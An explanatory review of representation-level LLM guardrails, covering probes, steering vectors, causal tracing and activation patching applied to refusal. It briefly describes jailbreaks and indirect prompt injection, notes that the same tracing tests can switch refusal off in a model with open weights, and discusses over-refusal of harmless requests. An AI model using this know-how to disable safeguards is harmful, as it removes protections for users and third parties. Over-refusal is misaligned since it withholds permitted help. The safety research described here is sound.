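# Causal analysis and representation steering as a guardrail for large language models, compared with other representation-level defences

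## Activations, probes, steering and two meanings of "causal"

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but the training has gaps, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to exploit one of them. Guardrails detect, block or correct harmful output while a model is in use. Many of them filter text, either the user's prompt or the model's answer. Representation-level defences work inside the network. They read or edit the numbers it computes while producing an answer, or retrain it to compute different ones.

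Some of these defences use causal analysis, which can help identify the activations worth changing and refine the change itself. Researchers call both uses "causal", but they rely on different kinds of evidence, and a guardrail may involve one without the other.

### How a transformer passes activations along

Practically every large language model today is a transformer, which is a stack of layers. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has 12 layers in its small version and 48 in its largest. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer then updates the vector at every token position. The vector at one layer and one position is an activation. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update like this:

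$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the activation at position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other positions, and $m$ comes from the MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the existing activation, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own vector. In models of this type, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

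Researchers often record activations at the last token of a prompt because attention has by then carried information from all the earlier text to that position, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains. They can also change the model's behaviour by adding a vector to the stream at some layer, since all later layers compute from the altered sum.

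### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts some property from activations. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained probes for truthfulness. They took TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and joined the questions to true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled examples. They ran each example through the model LLaMA-7B and saved the output $x$ of every attention head at the last token. Then they fitted, for each head, the function

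$$p(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle \theta, x \rangle)$$

which multiplies each number in $x$ by a weight from the vector $\theta$, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Four fifths of the examples served for fitting and the rest for testing. Many heads did no better than a coin toss. The best one, the 18th head in layer 14, reached 83.3%. The model's own answers were far less reliable than that: Li and colleagues put the difference between probe accuracy and answer accuracy at 40%.

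So information about truth is present at that head, but the probe does not show whether the model uses that information when writing the answer.

### Changing activations along a steering direction

A steering direction, or steering vector, is a vector in activation space whose addition, removal or rescaling shifts behaviour. The standard recipe for finding one is subtraction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from multiple-choice questions in which one option shows a behaviour, such as refusing, and the other shows its opposite. They write each question out twice, once ending with the letter of each option. The result is a contrast pair, two prompts alike except for the property under study. They record the activation at the answer letter, subtract within each pair, and average over all pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

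$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum \left[ a_L(p, c_{+}) - a_L(p, c_{-}) \right]$$

where $a_L(p, c_{+})$ is the activation at layer $L$ for question $p$ with the behaviour-matching answer, and $c_{-}$ is the opposite answer.

Suppose, to see the arithmetic, that an activation had two numbers in it instead of thousands, and that the first number tracked refusal and the second tracked the topic. (Real coordinates rarely have so neat a meaning.) Take one pair about chemistry and one about banking:

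| Pair | Refusing answer | Complying answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | (4, 6) | (1, 5) | (3, 1) |
| Banking | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) |
| Average | (3.5, 3.5) | (1.5, 3.5) | (2, 0) |

The steering direction is (2, 0). The topic has dropped out, mostly because both members of a pair share it, and the small remainder cancels between the two pairs. If a new prompt has the activation (1, 4), adding the direction once gives (3, 4), which is further towards refusal on the same topic, and subtracting it gives (−1, 4). Removing the activation's component along the direction, an operation called projection, leaves (0, 4). *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) uses projection as well as addition and subtraction. It also uses a direction for reading, by taking its dot product with the activation as a score (here 2 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 2).

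Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the refusing option on 50 held-out questions. It was 0.78 without steering, 0.56 after they subtracted the vector and 0.86 after they added it. Larger multiples of the vector made the model's free-form text worse, which limits how strongly the model can be steered.

The best direction for reading a property may not be the best one for changing it. When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B along the probe's weight vector $\theta$, its combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 30.5% to 34.8%. Steering along the difference of averages raised it to 42.3%. A random direction raised it to 31.2%, so the probe direction did only slightly better than chance.

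### Observing a correlation and making an intervention

The theory behind the word "causal" in these papers comes mostly from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its central notation, the do-operator, distinguishes setting a value from observing it. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to refusal. Let $h$ be an activation and $y$ the model's decision to refuse. Observing means checking whether $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$, that is, whether knowing the activation helps to predict refusal. Intervening means overwriting the activation with a chosen value $\tilde{h}$, running the rest of the computation, and looking at $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$.

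A neuron's activity can predict refusal without affecting it. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the prompts on which a certain neuron is active and 10% of all others. The neuron may drive refusal. Or an earlier layer may detect that a request is dangerous, and this signal may feed the neuron and the refusal along separate paths. The earlier signal is then a confounder, a common cause of two variables that can make one appear to cause the other. A probe performs equally well in both cases. Setting the neuron to zero on the same prompts distinguishes them, because the refusal rate falls if the neuron drives refusal and stays at 90% if it doesn't.

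Language models are unusually well suited to such experiments because a researcher can run the same prompt repeatedly and change one activation each time. A doctor, by contrast, cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) describes this as a major advantage of applying causal methods to neural networks.

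People tend to claim more from a successful intervention than it proves. According to Joshi and colleagues, it shows that a change at one location in the network alters refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that this location is the only refusal mechanism, since other routes through the network may have the same effect, or that the effect will hold up against new jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues propose further tests. The first is to remove the activity and see whether the behaviour disappears, which they take as evidence of necessity. The second is to restore the activity and see whether the behaviour returns, which they take as evidence of sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues are stricter about necessity. They treat it as a claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt, which average effects over many prompts cannot settle.

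### Causal tracing and the removal of confounders

In the older usage, an analysis is causal because researchers intervened on a component and checked whether the output changed. Vig and colleagues brought this approach into language-model research through causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. In their study of gender bias, the example model follows "The nurse said that" with "he" at a probability of 3.1% and "she" at 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. This change in the ratio is the total effect of the swap. To measure the indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt but give a single neuron or attention head the value it would have had with "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the part of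 the effect that passes through that component. In GPT-2 small, on one of their bias datasets, intervening on ten attention heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144.

Meng and colleagues extended the idea to facts. They garbled the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored the original activations one at a time to see which of them brought the answer back. This method, called causal tracing, locates influential components by patching or removing each in turn. Across 1,000 facts, garbling the subject in GPT-2 XL lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. A probe could not have shown that one activation has so large an effect.

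The other meaning of "causal" concerns how one estimates the steering direction. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLMGuardrail, a system that is causal in the sense that it removes a confounder. Its example is the contrast pair "I love talking about weddings" and "I hate talking about weddings". Both sentences have the same topic, and Panickssery and colleagues say of their own pairs that keeping the question constant cancels confounding variables. Chu and colleagues disagree. Training text associates weddings with happiness, and they argue that this association leaks into the activations being subtracted. In the numerical example above, if both pairs had been about chemistry and the activations had been the same, the average difference would have been (3, 1), and every use of it would have pushed the model towards chemistry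 as well as refusal. An association survives the subtraction only if it shifts the two prompts' activations by different amounts. LLMGuardrail trains an add-on to the model that removes such associations before the subtraction.

The two meanings share a word because, in Pearl's theory, an experiment cuts the link between a confounder and the variable the experimenter sets, and statistical adjustment tries to get the same result when no clean experiment is available. But a method can do one without doing the other. LLMGuardrail chooses which layers to modify by probe accuracy, which is a correlation. It intervenes when it steers, as every steering method does, but it does not use interventions to choose where to steer. The tracing work of Meng and colleagues uses interventions to establish which activations matter, but it involves no steering direction for a confounder to distort. A developer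 could carefully trace a model's influential layers, take a plain average difference there, and still get a steering direction distorted by a confounder.

A looser usage of "causal" is more troublesome than either of these. *SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025), a survey of causality methods for model security, properly defines a neuron's causal effect as the change in a safety verdict when the neuron is set to zero. Measuring this for every neuron takes too much computation, so *SoK* also describes a shortcut, which is to fit a logistic regression that predicts safety from a layer's activations and take the size of each neuron's weight as the strength of its causal influence. This shortcut is a probe, so the imaginary neuron with the 90% refusal rate could get a large weight whether or not it had any effect.

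This kind of slippage seems common. Joshi and colleagues judged that about half of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers could be read as stronger than the evidence allows, though they attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for a section stating the assumptions behind causal claims in ten hand-picked papers, coded by a single reader, and found none. A follow-up on 30 papers with two readers also found none, but those readers worked from titles and abstracts. These results suggest a habit without establishing its rate, but they are reason enough to check what the designers of a "causal" guardrail changed and what happened to the output.

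### Two lines of work before 2024

Tracing and steering developed largely separately. Vig and colleagues in 2020 and Meng and colleagues in 2022 tried to find where in the network a behaviour comes from, and Meng and colleagues used what they found to change a fact by editing the model's weights. Work on steering grew quickly in 2023. Li and colleagues shifted activations in a few dozen attention heads, which they chose by probe accuracy. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) showed that the difference between activations for "Love" and "Hate" could shift the sentiment of a model's text. Zou and colleagues then named the field representation engineering and presented it as a top-down alternative to studying neurons and circuits, a contrast they borrowed from neuroscience. They divided the field into reading and control, and the survey *Representation Engineering for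 Large-Language Models* (2025) keeps that division. At the end of 2023, Panickssery and colleagues chose their layer by steering at each one in turn and keeping the one that worked best. Of the 2023 steering work described here, this rough intervention on whole layers came closest to tracing.

### How researchers score a guardrail

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result. An attempt may be a jailbreak or an indirect prompt injection, which hides a command in outside content, such as an email, to trick an AI agent into obeying it. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. On harmful prompts, the two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model steered too hard may produce gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor useful to an attacker. Chu and colleagues' toxicity test identifies refusals by certain keywords,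 a method that can miss refusals worded unusually.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program. A guardrail that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the over-refusal rate. Steering tends to increase over-refusal as it reduces successful attacks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for eleven categories of refusal and found that the directions differed, but steering along them produced the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

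Defences that only detect harm need other measures. Say a detector sees 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and it flags 120, of which 80 are harmful. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 80/120 or 67%. Its recall, the share of harmful prompts that it catches, is 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.73$$

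F1 depends on the threshold at which the detector flags a prompt, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

AUROC also doesn't account for how rare harmful prompts are, so it can make a detector look much better than it would be in use. The detector above wrongly flags 40 of 900 harmless prompts, or 4.4%. If only 100 of 100,000 prompts were harmful, a detector with the same error rates would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 4,440 harmless ones. Its AUROC would be unchanged, but its F1 would fall from 0.73 to about 0.03.

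## Tracing which components change the answer to a harmful request

A developer who plans to edit a model's activations must first decide which ones to edit. A model with 7 billion parameters has around 30 layers, each with an attention block, an MLP block and thousands of neurons. To narrow the choice with causal tracing, the developer takes a request that the model should refuse and a similar harmless one, then tests which parts of the network account for the difference between the two answers.

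Two recent studies gave nearly opposite results. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, traced harmful requests through six models and attributed the harmful content to the late layers. Zhao and colleagues removed layers and found that the early ones mattered most. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team changed and how it measured the result.

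### Patching one component at a time

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another run. The procedure of Ganguli and Moraffah follows the usual outline, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out as a recipe:

1. Write contrast pairs. Ganguli and Moraffah used a modified version of AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A language model had given each request a harmless partner by swapping a few keywords, so a request for a bomb-making tutorial has as its partner a request for a tutorial on making a book.
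2. Run the model on both prompts. Save the activations from the harmless run and the next-token probabilities from both.
3. Run the harmful prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one from the harmless run. Let the model recompute everything that depends on it.
4. Measure how far the next-token probabilities have moved towards those of the harmless run.
5. Restore the component, go on to the next one, and average the results over many pairs.

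A component can be a whole layer, the output of an attention or MLP block, a few neurons, or the activation at one token position. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large components and moving to smaller ones. Ganguli and Moraffah tested all of these sizes.

The direction of copying affects which components the test finds. For example, two components might respond to the dangerous word in a prompt, with the model refusing only when both are active. Copying harmless activations into either one during the harmful run stops the refusal, so this test finds both. Copying harmful activations into just one of them during the harmless run doesn't produce a refusal, because the other is still inactive. If either component alone is enough for a refusal, switching one off changes nothing, but switching one on makes the model refuse. Heimersheim and Nanda treat copying harmless activations into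 the harmful run as a test of necessity, and copying harmful activations into the harmless run as a test of sufficiency.

Ganguli and Moraffah copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful one. This tests whether a component is necessary for refusal, and it can miss components that have a backup. Such backups exist in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components compensated for about 70% of the effect that researchers had removed, so the original component looked less than a third as important as it was.

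### The indirect effect

To measure the result, Ganguli and Moraffah compare whole probability distributions over the next token. Let $P_{hf}$ be the distribution after the harmful prompt, $P_{hl}$ the one after the harmless prompt, and $P^{*}_{hf}(M)$ the one after the harmful prompt with component $M$ patched. The distance between two distributions is the sum, over every token in the vocabulary, of the absolute difference between its two probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no token in common. The indirect effect is the distance before patching minus the distance after:

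$$\mathrm{IE}(M) = |P_{hf} - P_{hl}| - |P^{*}_{hf}(M) - P_{hl}|$$

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with made-up probabilities:

| Next token | Harmless run | Harmful run | Harmful run, late MLP patched | Harmful run, final MLP patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "Sure" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "The" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Distance from harmless run | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
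| Indirect effect | | | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Before patching, the distance is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2. Patching the late MLP halves it, for an indirect effect of 0.6. Patching the final MLP pushes the output further from the harmless run, so its effect is negative. No patch could have an effect above 1.2 here, because the distance can't fall below zero.

A patch can change the output and still have an effect of zero. If it had produced the probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, for example, the distance would still be 1.2. Vig and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their gender-bias study by tracking two chosen words, "he" and "she". The distance used here doesn't require choosing words, but it also counts changes in wording that are unrelated to safety.

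### Late layers, MLP blocks and the end of the prompt

The six models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 families and had 1 to 7 billion parameters. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and others were instruction-tuned, which means they were trained further to follow requests. In all six, patching the middle layers had almost no effect, patching late layers had a clearly positive effect, and patching the final layer had a negative effect.

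The positive effect came mainly from the MLP blocks. In the late layers it was about 0.15 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.25 for Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.05 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.01 for its base version. Most attention blocks scored near zero, and those in the first layer were strongly negative. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that early attention establishes that a request is harmful, and that late MLP blocks turn this information into an answer.

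Their layer-level figures seem inconsistent with their description of the method. They write that they replaced all hidden states at a layer, meaning the activations at every token position, with those from the harmless run. Later layers compute only from those states. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, the patched run should therefore reproduce the harmless output exactly, and the effect should be as large as possible at every layer, including the last. That procedure cannot produce values near or below zero. Perhaps the software replaced only what each layer adds to the residual stream, or perhaps many of the prompts differed in length. The MLP and attention figures are safer to rely on, because there the patch replaces only one block's output before it is added to the stream.

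Patching by token position had the largest effects in the last quarter of the prompt. Ganguli and Moraffah suggest this is because phrases such as "in a video game", which often come at the end, recast a harmful request as a harmless one. A simpler explanation is that the model makes its prediction from the last position, which the other positions have few chances left to influence in late layers. Any request, harmful or not, would probably show the same concentration.

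At the finest level, they patched neurons in small blocks. Each block had an effect of about one ten-thousandth, and in most models no layer stood out. They inferred that a very sparse set of neurons controls harmful output, but a sparse set should have produced a few large effects. Small effects everywhere would be expected if many neurons contributed.

They also traced the bomb and book pair through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose 28 layers they number from 0 to 27. The effect was 0.11 at layer 20, 0.26 at layer 22, 0.13 at layer 24 and −0.08 at layer 27. They propose a two-stage mechanism in which late layers produce a signal to refuse or comply and the final layer acts on it. On this account, patching only the final layer would make it conflict with the signal it receives, and the output would collapse. A simpler possibility is that a final layer's output fits the stream that produced it,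 so transplanting it into another run may do damage whatever the topic.

The effect of 0.26 shows that the output moved towards the harmless run, but the most likely next tokens give little idea of what that movement meant. The top token after the bomb prompt was "calor" before patching and "shelter" after patching layer 22 or 24. Ganguli and Moraffah treat this change as a sign that the model had bypassed its safety training, but neither word looks like the start of a refusal or of a tutorial.

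### Refusal or the source of harm

Ganguli and Moraffah interpret a positive effect as a contribution to harmful behaviour. That interpretation depends on how the model responded to the harmful prompt. They describe the prompt as "meant to be rejected", and safety-trained models usually reject plain requests of this kind. When Zhao and colleagues gave three such models 500 AdvBench prompts, no prompt produced a harmful answer.

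If the model refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one, a patch that moves the output towards the harmless run makes a refusal less likely. In the table above, for example, patching the late MLP lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 0.7 to 0.4. Such a component helps to produce the refusal, so a developer who mistook it for the source of harm and suppressed it would weaken the model's defences. Ganguli and Moraffah similarly conclude that refusal signals originate in the late MLP blocks, though they also attribute harmful output to failures in those blocks.

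One of their own comparisons fits the refusal reading well. When they repeated the layer test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after adding AdaSteer, a defence that adjusts activations while the model runs, the mean effect across all layers fell from 0.0119 to 0.0007. If the effect measures how easily a patch can turn a refusal into an answer, a model that refuses more firmly should show a smaller effect.

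But the effect may also be unrelated to refusal. Suppose a model complies with both requests and the three tokens are "Sorry", "bomb" and "book". The harmful run gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the harmless run gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A patch that produces 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 has an indirect effect of 0.8, although the probability of "Sorry" stays at 0.1 and only the subject of the answer changes.

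The base models give some reason to take this seriously. Developers add most refusal behaviour after the base model is complete, yet the late MLP effect was about 0.15 in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.2-3B it rose from 0.01 to 0.05 with instruction tuning, which is more consistent with a role in refusal. A control comparing two harmless requests, such as tutorials on making a book and a cake, would show how much of the effect comes from the topic alone. Researchers would need runs in which the model complied with a harmful request to find what makes it comply.

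A model may also judge that a request is harmful and decide to refuse it in separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the formatting tokens that follow it and prepare the model to reply. At the last instruction token, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, while at the formatting tokens they clustered by whether the model refused. The two groupings did not always agree, and in one task steering along a harmfulness direction had the opposite effect to steering along a refusal direction. A patch that covers the whole end of a prompt could therefore mix the harmfulness and refusal signals.

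### Removing layers points to the early ones

Zhao and colleagues removed consecutive layers, passing activations directly across the gap, and had the shortened model answer harmful requests. GPT-4o judged whether the complete answers were harmful. For more than nine in ten requests, at least one such removal turned a refusal into a harmful answer.

To compare single layers, Zhao and colleagues counted how often each one belonged to a group whose removal had this effect. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, layer 2 belonged to such a group for about 76% of requests, the highest share of any layer. The share fell steeply up to layer 5, then more slowly, and was close to zero beyond layer 13. They conclude that layers 2 to 12 recognise harmful content, and they call the effect of layers 19 to 32 negligible.

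Early layers matter for nearly everything a model does, so removing them may simply have broken the model. Using a judge partly addresses this concern, because a garbled answer is not a harmful one. A separate weakness is that the count credits every layer in a removed group equally. If only layer 2 mattered, removing layers 2 and 3 together would still count in favour of layer 3. The general location is therefore more believable than the exact boundary at layer 12.

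A different intervention on the same model shifted the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones, in one group of layers at a time. This changed the model's decision on 66.8% of requests when applied to layers 2 to 8, 58.4% for layers 12 to 18, and 54.8% for layers 22 to 28. So changing activations reversed more than half of the decisions even in layers that the model could apparently do without.

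Both results can be true because each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Removing layer 25, for example, tests whether the decision depends on what that layer adds. The sum from earlier layers stays the same, including any information about the danger of the request. Shifting the representation at layer 25 tests whether the decision can still be influenced at that depth, because it changes the whole sum that later layers read, even if layer 25 itself added nothing.

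A further test supports the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues zeroed neurons that their probe had marked as relevant to safety. This changed 10.8% of decisions when the neurons were in layers 2 to 8, but only 0.4% when they were in layers 22 to 28. Overwriting the stream in late layers, by contrast, had a large effect.

### Why the two studies disagree

Ganguli and Moraffah's patches remove one block's contribution and put a harmless one in its place, so they delete as well as overwrite.

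| | Patching (Ganguli and Moraffah) | Removal (Zhao and colleagues) | Shifting (Zhao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One component takes its activation from another run | Consecutive layers disappear | Activations in a group of layers move in a chosen direction |
| Comparison | A similar harmless request | The same request in the full model | The same request without the shift |
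| Measure | Distance between next-token distributions | Verdict on the whole answer | Verdict on the whole answer |
| Largest effect | Late layers, mainly MLP blocks | Layers 2 to 12 | Layers 2 to 8, with late layers not far behind |

These differences explain much of why patching early blocks had so little positive effect. When the patch replaces an early MLP's output, the dangerous word is still in the prompt and the residual stream, so later layers can read it again and restore much of what the patch removed. After a late patch, few layers remain to undo the change. Removing several early layers at once also removes some of the components that might have compensated.

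The measures affect the results in the same direction. A late MLP block adds its output close to the point where the model computes its next-token probabilities, so patching it can easily change them. But this may not change whether the model refuses, since "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I'd be glad to". A verdict on the whole answer isn't affected by such changes in wording, but it also misses real effects that fall short of a threshold. If removing a layer lowered the probability of a refusal from 0.9 to 0.6 and the model always chose the likelier option, the verdict would not change.

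The models differ as well. The layer-by-layer figures above come from LLaMA2-7B, which Ganguli and Moraffah did not trace.

Both sets of results fit the idea that early layers detect a dangerous request, the residual stream carries that information forward, and late layers turn it into words. Ganguli and Moraffah propose something similar. The late-layer findings are more encouraging for developers because they suggest that a defence can still intervene after the model has detected the danger. Ganguli and Moraffah built a simple steering defence on that idea. However, an effect at a layer does not establish that the layer is a good place for a permanent edit. Anyone with access to a model's weights can also use these same tests to switch refusal off.

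### Choosing the contrast and the measure

Technical details, such as how researchers corrupt the prompt and score the output, can change where an effect seems to be. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated several well-known experiments, varying both.

Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject of each prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that represent its tokens. With that method, Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL when they restored the MLP activations. The peak was no longer prominent when they instead swapped one subject for another, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, using 145 pairs of facts. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

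Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training. In a task where GPT-2 small must name the person who receives an object, certain attention heads normally place 58% of their attention on the correct name. Swapping names preserved this pattern, with the names' roles exchanged. With noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping tokens wherever possible.

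The AdvBench pairs meet this standard because both prompts are ordinary sentences, but removing layers does not, because the resulting network was never trained in that form. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score answers during training. It gives a similar warning about setting activations to zero and treats this method as a fallback for cases without a contrast pair.

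Even a natural pair reveals only components that respond to the difference between its two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a sentence about which country the person leads. Patching can find where the model distinguishes the two politicians, but not the components that establish that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. The bomb and book prompts differ in both danger and subject, and patching between them misses any component that responds to the request for a tutorial. Another pair in the same dataset changes a request to "exploit" software vulnerabilities into one to "identify" them. The subject stays nearly the same, so a positive effect there would be better evidence about harm.

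Zhang and Nanda prefer to score the output by the logit difference and advise against using the probability of one answer. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and the difference between the logits of two chosen answers can keep falling when a probability has almost reached zero. In GPT-2 small, measuring by probability failed to detect a head that works against the correct name. The corrupted prompt had already reduced the probability of that name to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, which was too little to stand out.

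In a study of refusal, the two answers could be a typical first word of a refusal and one of a compliant reply. A patch that only changed "bomb" to "book" would then have little effect on the measure. But researchers have to choose the words in advance, and refusals can begin in many ways. Ganguli and Moraffah's distance needs no chosen words and detects unexpected changes, so it makes sense to report both measures.

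Patching several layers together requires similar care. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of neighbouring MLP layers with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The joint effect usually peaked at least 20% higher than the sum, and in one setting 75% higher, so layers in a window may together have an effect that none of them has alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and attributing a window's result to the window as a whole. The same caution applies to the groups of layers that Zhao and colleagues removed.

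### Estimating effects from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass (one complete run of the model) for every component and every pair of prompts, so the number of passes for $n$ pairs and $k$ components grows with $n \times k$ (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). Ganguli and Moraffah give the example of a model whose activations are 2,048 numbers long, which they divide into 1,024 blocks per layer. Over 16 layers, that makes 16,384 patched runs for one pair and about 8.2 million for 500 pairs.

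Attribution patching estimates the same effects far more cheaply. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output measure changes as an activation changes. If $a$ is a component's activation in the run under study, $a'$ is its activation in the other run and $F$ is the output measure, the estimate is

$$F(a') - F(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a F$$

A single backward pass, which runs from the network's output to its input, supplies the gradients for every component. According to *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. For 500 pairs, that is 1,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes, however many components there are.

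The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from $a$ to $a'$. This assumption can fail badly for refusal. Suppose the probability of refusing is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(a)$ for a single number $a$, which equals 4 in the harmful run and −1 in the harmless one. The patch lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.27, a change of −0.71. But at $a = 4$ the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.018, so attribution patching predicts a change of 0.018 × (−5), or about −0.09. It misses seven eighths of the effect because the probability of refusing starts so close to 1. A logit difference would avoid the problem in this example, since the logit equals $a$ and so changes at a constant rate.

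Such errors are common in practice. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated and exact effects in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching and 27th by the estimate. They trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, so examining only the patched component won't reveal it.

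Zhang and Wang calculate how quickly the gradient is changing and use this to correct the estimate. This takes two backward passes per component for each prompt, so they suggest reserving it for suspicious cases. To find these, they divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate, and flag a component when the ratio reaches 0.3. In the refusal example the ratio is about 2.4. The correction moves the estimate from −0.09 to −0.30, which is still less than half of the true change. On one of their tasks, a single correction more than doubled the error, and they had to divide the patch into several smaller steps.

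Another approach averages the gradient at several points between the two runs. In the example, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points between 4 and −1 gives an estimate of −0.72, which is almost exactly right but takes five gradient calculations instead of one. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a version of this method, called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, to study refusal steering.

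Researchers can also patch a small sample of components exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many estimates for the same prompt err in the same direction. They take the median error in the sample and adjust all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. On the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates exactly. The tests covered grammar, factual recall and choosing the right name in a sentence, so how well the adjustment works for refusal is unknown. A developer tracing refusals can still use gradients to shortlist components, as long as they then check the whole shortlist, and a few components the estimate ranked low, with exact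 patching.

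## Checking that a located component is a good place to intervene

A site that does well in tracing, or where a probe is highly accurate, can still be a poor place for a guardrail to intervene. Tracing gives a developer a shortlist of layers and token positions where changing the activations changes the output. A guardrail's edit must also work on prompts nobody has traced, usually without a second run to copy activations from, and it must prevent the harmful action without disrupting ordinary work.

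### Tracing did not predict where facts could be edited

After tracing facts, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that rewrites one fact by changing the weights of a single MLP layer. They chose the layer from average tracing results. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing is a good guide to which layer to edit for an individual fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. Then they used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer.

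The size of the tracing effect was a poor predictor of edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so this comparison left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Adding the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 percentage points more, even though much of the variation was still unexplained.

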